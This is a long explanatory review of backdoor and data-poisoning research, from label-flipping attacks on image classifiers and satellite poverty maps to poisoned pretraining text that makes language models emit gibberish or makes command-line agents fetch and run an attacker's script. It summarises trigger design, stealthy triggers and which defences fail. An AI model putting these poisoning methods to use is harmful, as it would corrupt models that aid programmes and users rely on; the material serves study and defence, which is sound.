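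The river only partly meets the other two conditions. In the worked example, 5% of clusters are riverside, but the attacker changes only 80 of their 100 labels, and the 20 unchanged labels contradict the rule. The river is also a less simple pattern than the nine-pixel trigger. A river 60 metres wide that crosses a 6.72 km image covers about 450 of its 50,000 pixels, or 0.9%, which is the same share that the trigger covers in a CIFAR-10 photograph. But the trigger is always in the same corner, while a river bends and can cross the image anywhere, so a network might need more examples to learn it.

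The river also has an advantage when developers randomly flip, crop or recolour training images, as they often do to make a model more robust. The paper concedes that elaborate versions of this could severely disrupt its corner-pixel trigger. Flipping an image, for example, moves those pixels to another corner but leaves the river recognisable as a river.

### Why the early attacks lost accuracy

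If 5% of the training images have a feature, about 5% of the test images will have it too. A model that has learned the false rule mislabels most of them, so its clean accuracy falls. For the convolutional network in the table, about 4.5% of test images have the feature and are not frogs. The model labels 89.9% of these as frogs, which is about 4% of all test images. Xu and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as directly proportional to the poisoning rate. Lowering the rate reduces this loss, but it usually also weakens the backdoor.

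In *Label Poisoning Is All You Need* (2024), Jha, Hayase and Oh present FLIP, a method that uses a stand-in model trained on images with an added trigger. FLIP searches for false labels on unaltered images that would make another model behave like the stand-in, so it does not start from a feature that a person could name. Its success depends heavily on how similar the two models are. In tests by Xu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 3% of labels poisoned, FLIP succeeded 86.3% of the time against a network similar to the stand-in and 3.4% of the time against a vision transformer.

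FLIP also lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points when it targeted images from every class. When it targeted a single class, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points on average, but accuracy on that class fell by 13.3 points. Across six image collections, the earlier label-only methods had to poison 10% of the labels to succeed about half the time, and they lowered accuracy by 8.6 points.

This trade-off affects the riverside attacker differently. An attacker who can add the trigger at will wants it to be rare in ordinary images, because each ordinary image that carries it produces an error that might reveal the attack. The riverside attacker wants these errors, since each riverside village wrongly scored as severely poor receives money. No technique can pay more of these villages without causing more errors. The experiments would reveal the errors because they measure clean accuracy against correct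 labels, which a poverty mapmaker with a single survey file may not have.

### Searching for an easier trigger

Xu and colleagues aim to keep the attack's success rate high while poisoning far fewer labels. They train a set of networks to find a feature instead of choosing one by hand. The feature must already exist in the data, be irrelevant to the model's real task, and make inputs that have it easy to separate from those that don't.

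A generator network redraws each photograph in two versions, one with a hidden switch on and one with it off. A second network learns to distinguish the redrawn photographs from real ones, and the generator improves until the second network mostly fails. This keeps the feature that the switch controls within the range found in real photographs. A third network predicts from the redrawn photograph whether the switch was on. Training rewards the generator when this prediction is easy, so the two versions become clearly different. The generator and the second network also receive the photograph's true class, such as "cat" or "ship". This steers the switch towards controlling something that varies within every class rather than the class itself.

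In most of the collections, the switch came to control colour. For handwritten digits it controlled stroke thickness, and for celebrity portraits it controlled the background colour.

To poison the data, the attacker runs the third network on the real training photographs and gives the target label to those with the highest scores. When the model is in use, the attacker passes any image through the generator with the switch on. The researchers also tried a trigger chosen by hand, relabelling the darkest photographs and training a generator to darken others to match. The table compares the success rates for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 50,000 training images each. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

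| Labels poisoned | CIFAR-10, feature found by search | CIFAR-10, darkest images | CIFAR-100, feature found by search | CIFAR-100, darkest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (500 images) | 100% | 42.9% | 96.7% | 28.7% |
| 0.5% (250 images) | 100% | 11.4% | 92.1% | 8.1% |
| 0.1% (50 images) | 98.5% | 2.9% | 45.9% | 1.3% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point on the simpler datasets and by at most one point on traffic signs and other harder images. The attack also worked on four kinds of network, with success above 90% on every dataset tested. When the attacker could see only a tenth of the training data, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was still 90.3%, compared with 20.4% for FLIP. This matters for surveys because an interviewer or a regional office handles only part of the data.

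The weak results for dark images suggest that the riverside attacker, who also picks the trigger by hand, may also get weak results. But darkness may be an unusually poor trigger because it varies continuously, so the lightest photograph the attacker relabels is hardly darker than the darkest one left alone. A wide river, by contrast, is either in the image or not. The attacker could make the distinction clearer by relabelling every village on a wide river and none on a narrow stream, though fewer villages would then qualify.

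A larger difference is how the attacker triggers the backdoor. Xu and colleagues measured success on images that their generator had redrawn, and these appear to show the feature more strongly than the photographs the attacker relabelled. During training, the model began giving the target label to redrawn test images well before it did so for the relabelled photographs. The near-perfect success rates therefore apply to exaggerated triggers. In the satellite case, nobody alters the images to make a river more obvious before the ministry runs the model. The success rates of between 61% and 90% that *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* reports for features already present in the images are therefore a better guide.

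### Predicting a number instead of a category

Nearly all backdoor experiments use models that predict categories, but wealth scores are continuous. Xu and colleagues included what they describe as the first label-only backdoor for regression. They gave the CIFAR-10 photographs new labels for hue, saturation and brightness on scales from −1 to 1, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The search selected a border around the picture as the trigger because many of the photographs already had one.

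They measured the mean squared difference between the predictions for triggered images and the attacker's target, and the mean squared error on ordinary images. Taking square roots and stretching the scale to run from 0 to 100, like a wealth score, gives these figures:

| Labels poisoned | Typical distance from the attacker's target, triggered images | Typical error, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
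| None | 27.2 points | 5.7 points |
| 1% | 8.5 points | 5.9 points |
| 3% | 7.1 points | 6.2 points |

Poisoning 1% of the labels brought the predictions most of the way to the target and barely changed the ordinary error. A riverside prediction that missed a target of 10 by 8.5 points would still be below the cut-off of 25. Tripling the number of false labels helped the attacker only slightly more.

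The result shows that a label-only backdoor can work without categorical labels, but the task is much easier than predicting poverty. A picture's colours can be calculated from its pixels, and most of the clean model's error could come from noise the researchers added. Satellite images leave about a quarter of the variation in village wealth unexplained. In addition, the attacker's generator added the trigger, so the experiment did not test continuous labels with a trigger that was already in the images.

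### Poisoning one group

The experiments on subpopulation poisoning test unaltered inputs. Jagielski and colleagues selected groups either by matching recorded characteristics, such as age and race, or by using an algorithm to cluster examples that a neural network represented as similar. They then added genuine examples from the chosen group to the training data with false labels.

One of their datasets, close in subject to a poverty survey, is used to predict from census-style facts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With two false examples for every genuine one, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. In another test, a network classified faces by gender. Accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100% to 60%, while for white people aged 30 to 45 it fell by only 15.2 points. The second model received only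 pixels, with no record of age or race, so it apparently learned to distinguish these groups by itself. A poverty model could learn to distinguish riverside places in the same way, without a data column marked "river".

Groups whose members the network already represented as similar (clusters) were easier to poison than groups defined by recorded characteristics. On the faces, the five worst-hit clusters lost an average of 33.5 points of accuracy, compared with 19.2 points for the five worst-hit groups defined by recorded characteristics. So the riverside attack would work better if the model already represented riverside villages as similar. It might not, because a fishing village and a port city can share a river and have little else in common.

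Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, studied an attacker who flips existing labels, as the riverside attacker does. They consider an idealised classifier that gives one answer to each group and makes as few training errors as possible. Once more than half of a group's labels are false, they prove, this classifier must give the false answer for the whole group. Real networks only partly behave this way, and a model trained on squared error has no such threshold.

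In 1,626 poisoning experiments on images and text, Gupta and colleagues found that models with more adjustable numbers were significantly more vulnerable. They attribute this to large models having enough capacity to memorise the peculiarities of small groups, including false ones. Jagielski and colleagues had seen the same pattern on CIFAR-10. With one false example for each genuine one, the five worst-hit groups lost 32.7 points on average in a small network and 61.6 points in a large one. A ministry that replaced a simple linear model with a large neural network might get a better map but make this attack easier.

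### From photographs to village surveys

Poverty surveys are far smaller than most of these datasets, so poisoning rates are hard to compare. A rate of 0.1% means 50 false labels in CIFAR-10 but only two in a survey of 2,000 clusters. The riverside attack uses 80 false labels, or 4% of the survey. Compared with these experiments, that rate is high, but the number of false labels is ordinary.

Some experiments with small training sets favor the attacker. Adding 29 falsely labeled examples to the face classifier's 7,000 training images raised its error on one group by 50 points. Xu and colleagues also attacked a model that divides a photograph into regions, using 2,330 training images. When they poisoned 1% of them, or about 23 images, the typical distance between the model's output and the attacker's target fell by about half, while the ordinary error hardly changed. However, each of those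 images carries a label for every pixel, whereas a village has a single score. When the researchers shrank the CIFAR collections, the backdoor stopped working only at sizes where the models' clean accuracy had also fallen below 10%, which for CIFAR-10 is no better than guessing.

Noise in the survey labels is probably a smaller obstacle to the attack than it seems. When 80 of 100 riverside labels are false, the riverside scores have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so chance would move their average by about 1.5 points, while the attack moves it by 28. With five riverside clusters, chance would move the average by nearly 7 points, and a conservatively fitted model might not learn the difference.

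None of these experiments uses satellite images or combines a continuous label, a natural trigger and a training set as small as a national survey. In each one, either few or no images with the trigger keep their original labels, or added examples outnumber those that do. A direct test would be inexpensive. A researcher could take PovertyMap, the public benchmark of 19,669 labelled satellite images from Africa, identify the images that show a river, lower some of their wealth scores, retrain the model and compare its riverside predictions with the original labels.

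## Marks stamped on road signs and satellite images

Planting a backdoor is easier for an attacker who can edit the training images as well as the labels. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the basic method. The attacker copies some of the training images, adds a small mark to each copy, gives the copies a false label and trains the network as usual. The network learns to connect the mark with the false label, and it learns the intended task from the other images.

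Gu and colleagues considered customers who pay a cloud company to train a network or download one trained by someone else. In both cases the attacker runs the training, and the customer can only test the finished network on held-out images. The riverside attacker has much less power, because a ministry would train its own model on the poisoned file.

### A bright pixel and a yellow Post-it

The first experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A network trained on unaltered data classified 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom-right corner, which is dark in every unaltered image. In one version of the attack, the researchers labeled marked copies of one digit as another, and tried all 90 possible pairs. The networks gave the false label to at least 99.9% of marked test images, while their error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17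 percentage points.

In a harder version of the attack, the network was trained to read every marked digit as one higher, so that a marked 3 became a 4. The network therefore had to recognise the digit as well as the mark. It gave the attacker's answer for all but 0.56% of marked images. Its error on ordinary digits was 0.48%, slightly below the unpoisoned network's 0.50%. Marked images making up 10% of the training set were enough for the attack to work.

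For road signs, Gu and colleagues used 8,612 American images and a network that finds the signs in a picture and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They pasted a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto stop signs in the images and labelled those signs as speed-limit signs.

| Trigger | Marked stop signs classified as speed-limit signs | Average accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs |
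|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude from the averages that the poisoned networks would pass a customer's tests. But accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell by 3.6 to 12 points (last column), so a customer who checked each class separately against an unpoisoned network might have become suspicious.

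The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This is only one photograph, but it shows that a trigger learned from edited pictures can work as a physical object.

### What survives retraining

People usually build an image network by taking one already trained on a large collection of images and adapting it to their own task with a smaller collection. To test whether a backdoor survives this process, Gu and colleagues adapted the American network to Swedish road signs, which come in five classes. They kept its convolutional layers, the stacks of small pattern detectors that process the image first, and retrained the final layers from scratch on unpoisoned Swedish images.

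| Origin of the Swedish network | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on marked signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Poisoned American network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The mark lowered the poisoned network's accuracy by 13.3 points and the clean network's by 2.5. On ordinary signs the poisoned network did slightly better than the clean one, so a user would have had no reason to reject it. In the American network, the researchers found three groups of units in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the mark was present, and the same units responded to marked Swedish signs. The attacker could still cause errors because these units still detected the mark, but could no longer choose which errors because the user had replaced the layers that turn detection into an answer.

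Multiplying the strength of the connections into those units by 20 before publishing the network lowered accuracy on marked Swedish signs to 45.1%. Accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, to 68.3%, which a careful user might notice.

Poverty mapping often adapts existing networks in this way, such as the one first trained to predict night-time lights. If a ministry started from a poisoned network, the adapted version could still detect some mark or landscape feature. The ministry's own wealth labels would then determine whether that feature raised scores, lowered them or had no effect, so this is a poor way for an attacker to direct money to a chosen place.

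### Room for a second rule

It may seem odd that one network can learn a false rule so thoroughly without getting worse at its real task. The corner pixel shows why. Suppose a simple model distinguishes zeros from ones by adding up the brightness of the pixels, each multiplied by a weight, and answers "one" when the total is positive. Let p be the brightness of the corner pixel and v its weight:

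total = (weighted sum of all other pixels) + v × p

The corner pixel's brightness p is 0 in every ordinary image, so its weight v can take any value without changing the predictions on those images. If the attacker adds images of zeros with a bright corner and labels them "one", training raises v until the corner outweighs the other pixels. The model then reads a zero with a bright corner as a one, while its accuracy on ordinary digits can stay exactly the same.

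Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turn this spare room into a quantity that they call memorisation capacity. They start with a correct classifier for a two-class problem and the collection of all functions that the model could learn. The memorisation capacity is the largest number k of separate, non-empty sets of inputs for which both of these hold:

- For every way of assigning one of the two labels to each of the k sets, some function in the collection gives exactly those labels.
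- That function still agrees with the correct classifier on ordinary inputs with probability 1.

The second condition means that the sets can contain only inputs with zero probability in ordinary data, such as digits with a bright corner. For a model based on a weighted sum, the capacity is at least d − s, where d is the number of input dimensions and s is the number in which ordinary data vary. A collection of digits in which 100 pixels are always dark therefore allows at least 100 triggers, each with its own answer.

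Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack is possible if the capacity, counting only sets that the attacker's marks can produce, is at least one. If it is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the model's complexity and how reliable the backdoor has to be, but not on the amount of clean data, so the poisoned share of a large dataset can be tiny. The attacker may not need to see the data, because with enough unused dimensions a random mark will work with high probability.

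These proofs assume that a perfect classifier exists and that the model fits its training data without error, assumptions that are far from true for poverty maps. They also assume that the mark never occurs in ordinary data. In the worked example, 5% of the images show a river, so the false rule has to replace the one the model would learn from unpoisoned data. The variant that combined a river with a rare pale rectangle is closer to the theory, because fewer unpoisoned examples contradict the false rule.

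Models simpler than deep networks also have enough spare capacity to learn a backdoor. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, stamped a white square of 3 × 3 pixels on images of digits and clothing and trained three simple kinds of model: logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which rely on weighted sums, and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. With 5%, 10% or 20% of the 8,000 training images poisoned, the attack succeeded between 96.7% and 100% of the time.

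Attack success was lowest for logistic regression on clothing images with 5% of the training data poisoned. Poisoning 10% raised it to 98.8%, and poisoning 20% gave no further improvement. Since 5% was already nearly enough, the experiment reveals little about the minimum an attacker would need. Accuracy on ordinary digits never changed by more than 1.2 points. On ordinary clothing images, the largest loss was 3.3 points, for the support vector machine at the highest poisoning rate.

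Khan and Abusaqer also gave random wrong labels to unmarked images. At a rate of 20%, this lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on digits by 7.1 points, while the backdoor at the same rate lowered it by 0.25 points.

### The first attack on images taken from above

In *Susceptibility & defense of satellite image-trained convolutional networks to backdoor attacks*, Brewer, Lin and Runfola (2022) applied the method to overhead images. One of their two datasets, UC Merced, contains 2,100 aerial photographs, 100 for each of 21 kinds of land use, including rivers, beaches, harbours, car parks and dense housing. Each photograph is 256 pixels on a side and covers a square of ground about 77 metres wide.

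The other dataset consists of road images labelled by quality. According to Brewer's (2022) dissertation *Deep Learning from Space*, which includes the backdoor study, such labels came from thirty trained users who drove around Virginia with a phone app that measured vibration. The users' judgements of the road determined which vibration levels counted as high, middle or low quality. The labels covered 53,686 images and 2,400 km of road. Like wealth scores, they are based on measurements taken on the ground, so a person looking at an image could not easily tell whether its label was false.

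The trigger was a white square of 25 × 25 pixels in the corner of the image. The square covers just under 1% of a UC Merced photograph. The attacker changed the labels of the marked images to the target label. The attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100%. Brewer reports that success depended strongly on which classes the attacker combined and on features common in satellite images.

Such a wide range is surprising after the near-perfect results on digits, but memorisation capacity may explain it. The corner of a digit image is always dark, while pale rectangles are common in pictures of roofs, car parks and storage tanks. If many unpoisoned images already contain something similar to the trigger, their labels contradict the false rule. A user who tested only one pair of classes could easily conclude that the attack always works or that it never does.

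Brewer and colleagues then tried two standard detection methods. Activation clustering looks for a separate group among the training images of a class, using the numbers the network computes while processing them. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a small mark that would push any image towards a given label. Both had worked on ordinary photographs, but Brewer describes them as generally ineffective against this style of attack on satellite data.

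The team proposed a method called Class Similarity-Enhanced Activation Clustering, which, as its name suggests, adds a comparison between classes to activation clustering. Brewer presents it as a way to detect vulnerability to poisoning. Knowing that a model is vulnerable would help a mapmaker decide where to check labels, but it would not show that anyone had tampered with them.

The road study also shows how a backdoor might pass from one country's model to another's. Brewer adapted the Virginia model to Nigeria with only 1,000 local images and reached 94% accuracy. If someone had poisoned the American data, part of the backdoor could have remained in the adapted model, as happened when a model for American road signs was adapted to Swedish ones.

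### Triggers that people would miss

A white square in the corner is conspicuous to anyone who looks through the training images. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, replace it with a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. A wavelet transform separates an image into a coarse, blurred version and layers of fine detail. The attacker separates both the training image and a trigger image in this way and blends the two coarse versions:

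new coarse version = 0.6 × original + 0.4 × trigger

The attacker then rebuilds the picture from this blend and the original's fine detail. The edges of roofs and roads stay sharp, and only the gradual changes in brightness and colour differ. The trigger image combines ten pictures from the dataset, either averaged together or joined in strips.

Dräger and colleagues poisoned 30% of the training images, relabeling each as the next class on the list. They counted any misclassification of a marked image as a success, even if the network did not give the label the attacker chose, which is more generous than the usual attack success rate. They tested their method and Brewer's white square on UC Merced and on AID, a collection of 10,000 Google Earth images in 30 classes. The table gives the results for ResNet18, a common image network.

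| Trigger | UC Merced, accuracy on ordinary images | UC Merced, marked images misclassified | AID, accuracy on ordinary images | AID, marked images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | – | 94.7% | – |
| White square | 83.7% | 45.1% | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| Wavelet blend, joined strips | 93.8% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 97.6% |

The white square worked about twice as well on AID as on UC Merced at the same poisoning rate. The number of poisoned examples may partly explain the difference. The researchers trained on half of each collection, so 30% was 315 images for UC Merced and 1,500 for AID. Each class had its own false answer, so the network trained on about 15 poisoned examples per class in UC Merced and 50 in AID. The riverside attack used only 80 false labels, whereas poisoning 30% of its 2,000 survey clusters would mean falsifying 600.

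The two triggers differed most when the network had to label every pixel of an image as road, building, tree and so on. Across four networks and two collections of city images, the white square caused errors on 9% to 42% of pixels, while the wavelet blend caused errors on 83% to 90%. The small square probably has little influence on pixels far from it, whereas the blend reaches all of them. The lowest figures for the square may not reflect the attack, because networks without a backdoor also misclassify some pixels.

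*Stealth backdoor attack for remote sensing image classification* (2024) uses geological information in the images to make triggers that blend into the background.

An attacker can also hide a mark in the bands that many satellites record beyond the red, green and blue of an ordinary photograph, including several in the infrared. Islam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery*, used EuroSAT, a collection of 27,000 satellite images with 13 bands each, in ten classes. They gave the attacker full control of training, poisoned 10% of the images and chose "river" as the target label, so that the model would classify a marked motorway as a river.

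With a white square in all 13 bands, the attack succeeded on every marked test image, even when the square was only 2 × 2 pixels. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within about two points of the unpoisoned network's 93%. Islam and colleagues then tested which bands the network relied on to recognise rivers by giving it one band at a time and setting the others to zero. Six bands mattered most, including red, green and blue. Putting the square only in those six, or only in the other seven, worked almost equally well. A square in only the other seven would not appear in an ordinary colour picture, so a person checking the images by eye would miss it.

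The team tested eight defences on squares of nine sizes. When the squares were in all bands, Neural Cleanse failed in most cases, although it detected five of the nine in one type of network. Activation clustering detected only the largest square. STRIP, which alters an incoming image in several ways and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant, was the most successful. It detected six of the nine squares when they were in all bands and three when they were in the six important ones. The team writes in the paper's summary that no method could defend against the attack on selected bands, which is slightly too strong given those three detections.

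Removing the backdoor was also harder when the square was only in the important bands. Islam and colleagues reconstructed the trigger with Neural Cleanse and retrained the network to ignore the reconstruction. When squares 9 or 10 pixels wide were in all bands, this reduced the attack's success rate to 10–12%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The attack still succeeded every time when squares of the same size were only in the six important bands.

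### From an edited file to a mark on the ground

All of these experiments on overhead images added the trigger by editing image files. To use this kind of backdoor against a working aid programme, the attacker would have to put a physical mark on the ground or edit the images on their way to the model.

A physical mark would be difficult to make large enough. The 25-pixel square in UC Merced would be 7.5 metres wide on the ground, about the size of a large tarpaulin. In a poverty image 6.72 km wide, a square would have to be about 650 metres wide to fill the same share of the picture. The 2 × 2 pixel trigger from EuroSAT is more practical. It would be 20 metres wide at that collection's finest resolution, 10 metres per pixel, but 60 metres wide in a poverty image with 30-metre pixels.

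The mark would also look different from one image to the next. An edited square always sits in the same corner, aligned with the pixels, but a mark on the ground can appear anywhere in the frame and, because an overhead image has no natural top, at any angle. Networks can handle some of this variation. The American road signs appeared at many sizes and angles, and Gu and colleagues think their network built up its detector for the mark over several layers. An attacker would still probably need more poisoned examples than for a square in a fixed corner.

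Reproducing the trigger in every band would be harder still. The edited square was equally bright in all the bands it occupied, while real surfaces reflect some wavelengths much better than others. One of the six important bands in the EuroSAT experiment is meant to detect thin, high cloud at a wavelength that water vapour largely absorbs, so a mark on the ground would barely show in it.

Results from a related attack suggest caution about how well physical marks work. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) found that printed patterns designed to fool networks trained on unpoisoned data were far harder to make work in desert scenes viewed from above than in the conditions of earlier tests. A backdoor attacker has more freedom, because poisoned data can teach the network to respond to a large, plain mark, whereas a pattern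 aimed at an unpoisoned network has to exploit weaknesses the network already has.

Editing the images before they reach the model avoids these physical problems but requires access to the satellite operator or to the people who process its data. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018) points out that overhead images, unlike ordinary photographs, come with coordinates for each pixel and pass through quality control. An attacker could use the coordinates to work out exactly where to put a mark for a chosen village, but an auditor could also use them to compare the picture with another satellite's image of the same place. Someone who could edit the images might not need a backdoor, since replacing a picture of a prosperous village with one of a poor village could fool a model that had not been poisoned.

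Comparing images of the village from different bands or satellites would not expose the riverside attack, because a wide river appears in all of them.

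## Language models poisoned with a few hundred documents

Researchers usually give the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. Earlier studies assumed, for example, that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below. By this measure, larger models would seem harder to attack because they train on more text.

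*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption and found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

### Gibberish after a phrase

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power. The team also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

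The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a certain phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Anthropic explains in its summary of the study that an attacker might put such a phrase on a website to make models useless when they read the page. The behaviour was convenient to study because the team could measure it during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text.

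To measure success, they gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the phrase at the end, and let it continue writing. They then computed the perplexity of the continuation. If the model assigned probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n tokens it wrote,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that chose evenly among 50 tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 50. Random text has a higher perplexity than coherent text. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger phrase, because by then the text had visibly deteriorated.

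With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably on any model. The number needed varied somewhat, as the 7-billion and 13-billion models began to produce gibberish after training on somewhat more than 100 poisoned documents, while the smallest needed 150 or more and ended with the weakest backdoor.

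Ordinary documents do little to dilute this kind of poison because they don't contain the phrase and so never contradict the false rule. This fits Manoj and Blum's proofs about marks that never occur in ordinary data.

The team also tried a less destructive behaviour, switching from English to German. They continued training a half-trained public model, Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, on text in which 0.1% to 5% of the examples were poisoned. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often, whatever the percentage. The models needed more poisoned examples when these were concentrated in a few batches, the groups of examples that a model processes between adjustments. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the rule.

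### A few dozen examples in fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model for a task on a much smaller set of examples, closer in size to a poverty survey. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 English question-and-answer pairs. In the poisoned examples, they added a trigger phrase to the question and translated the answer into German. In all three sets, the attack success rate passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

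They fitted a formula to these results. With n examples in total, k of them poisoned, and a constant b of about 0.9,

success rate = (2/n)^(bᵏ)

Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for k gives

k = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/0.8)] / ln(1/b)

The logarithm of a logarithm grows so slowly that increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about 17%, whatever the value of b. The team cautions that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one may not hold far outside the range they tested.

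The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far the model's parameters move at each adjustment. With 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. An attacker who does not know the developer's settings therefore cannot know exactly how many poisoned examples to add.

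The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor in the attack's success when the team taught Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

### How clean training weakened the backdoor

Souly and colleagues tried several ways of removing a backdoor. When they continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the language switch gradually became less frequent. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier text, even though every version started with a success rate near 100%. With Llama, they put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, and the backdoor had almost disappeared after the model trained on 100,000 clean examples.

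Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. The team trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, to teach them to reply in English whatever the language of the question. About 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. A developer could do this without knowing the trigger but would have to guess what the backdoor does. That is realistic if the backdoor makes the model comply with dangerous requests, which developers already train against, but much less so if it causes a behaviour nobody has thought of.

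The researchers did not take the models they had poisoned with 250 documents to produce gibberish through the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They also tested only simple behaviours, in models much smaller than the largest in use. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as inserting flaws into code. Earlier researchers had found such behaviours harder to plant.

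### A backdoor in command-line agents

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), from Berkeley, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Anthropic and elsewhere, tested a more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built agents that carry out a user's requests by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could rewrite the script at any time without altering the model again.

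The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The poisoned part came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. The models then went through three stages of clean training. They first imitated about 144,000 examples of good answers and commands, then learned to prefer safe replies to unsafe ones, and finally practised on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check.

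Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths would occur anyway on that company's computers, so this trigger is natural, like the river. The agents responded to paths that weren't in the poisoned text as often as to paths that were.

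Hu and colleagues wrote the poisoned documents in two ways. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant saw the trigger and issued the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if documenting how a system worked. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the imitated conversations produced a success rate of 3.2%, compared with 92.7% for the prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a learned response but may not correct something the model has learned as a fact. The prose is also harder to filter out because it has no fixed format.

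The 92.7% figure comes from running each test request 32 times and counting a success if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once. The researchers argue that this is the right measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The table gives the rates on both measures for the prose documents, after all the clean training.

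| Parameters | File path, at least once in 32 tries | File path, average single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, average single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

On a single try, the file-path trigger worked on the largest agent about half the time. The rare string worked much less often, and its successes were concentrated on certain requests. If every try had the same 1.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be 1 − 0.982³² ≈ 44%, but the measured rate was 10.5%.

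Ordinary tests would not have exposed the backdoor, because the poisoned models scored about as well as unpoisoned ones on general knowledge and command-line tasks and issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of tries when the trigger was absent. Clean training hardly weakened the file-path backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the 32-try success rate was 92.0% after the first clean stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

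### Where the two studies seem to disagree

Souly and colleagues found that model size made little difference, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models were much more vulnerable. Their experimental designs may explain the disagreement. In Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment, larger models trained on more clean text, so the same poison was a smaller share of their data. In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens and the same poison, changing only model size. If larger models learn more from each rare example, this could roughly offset any dilution in the first experiment and have its full effect in the second, where the poison was not diluted.

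The studies also measured success at different points, with the gibberish rates taken right after pretraining and the agent rates taken after three more stages of training. Hu and colleagues think larger models may be better at retaining a rare association through later training.

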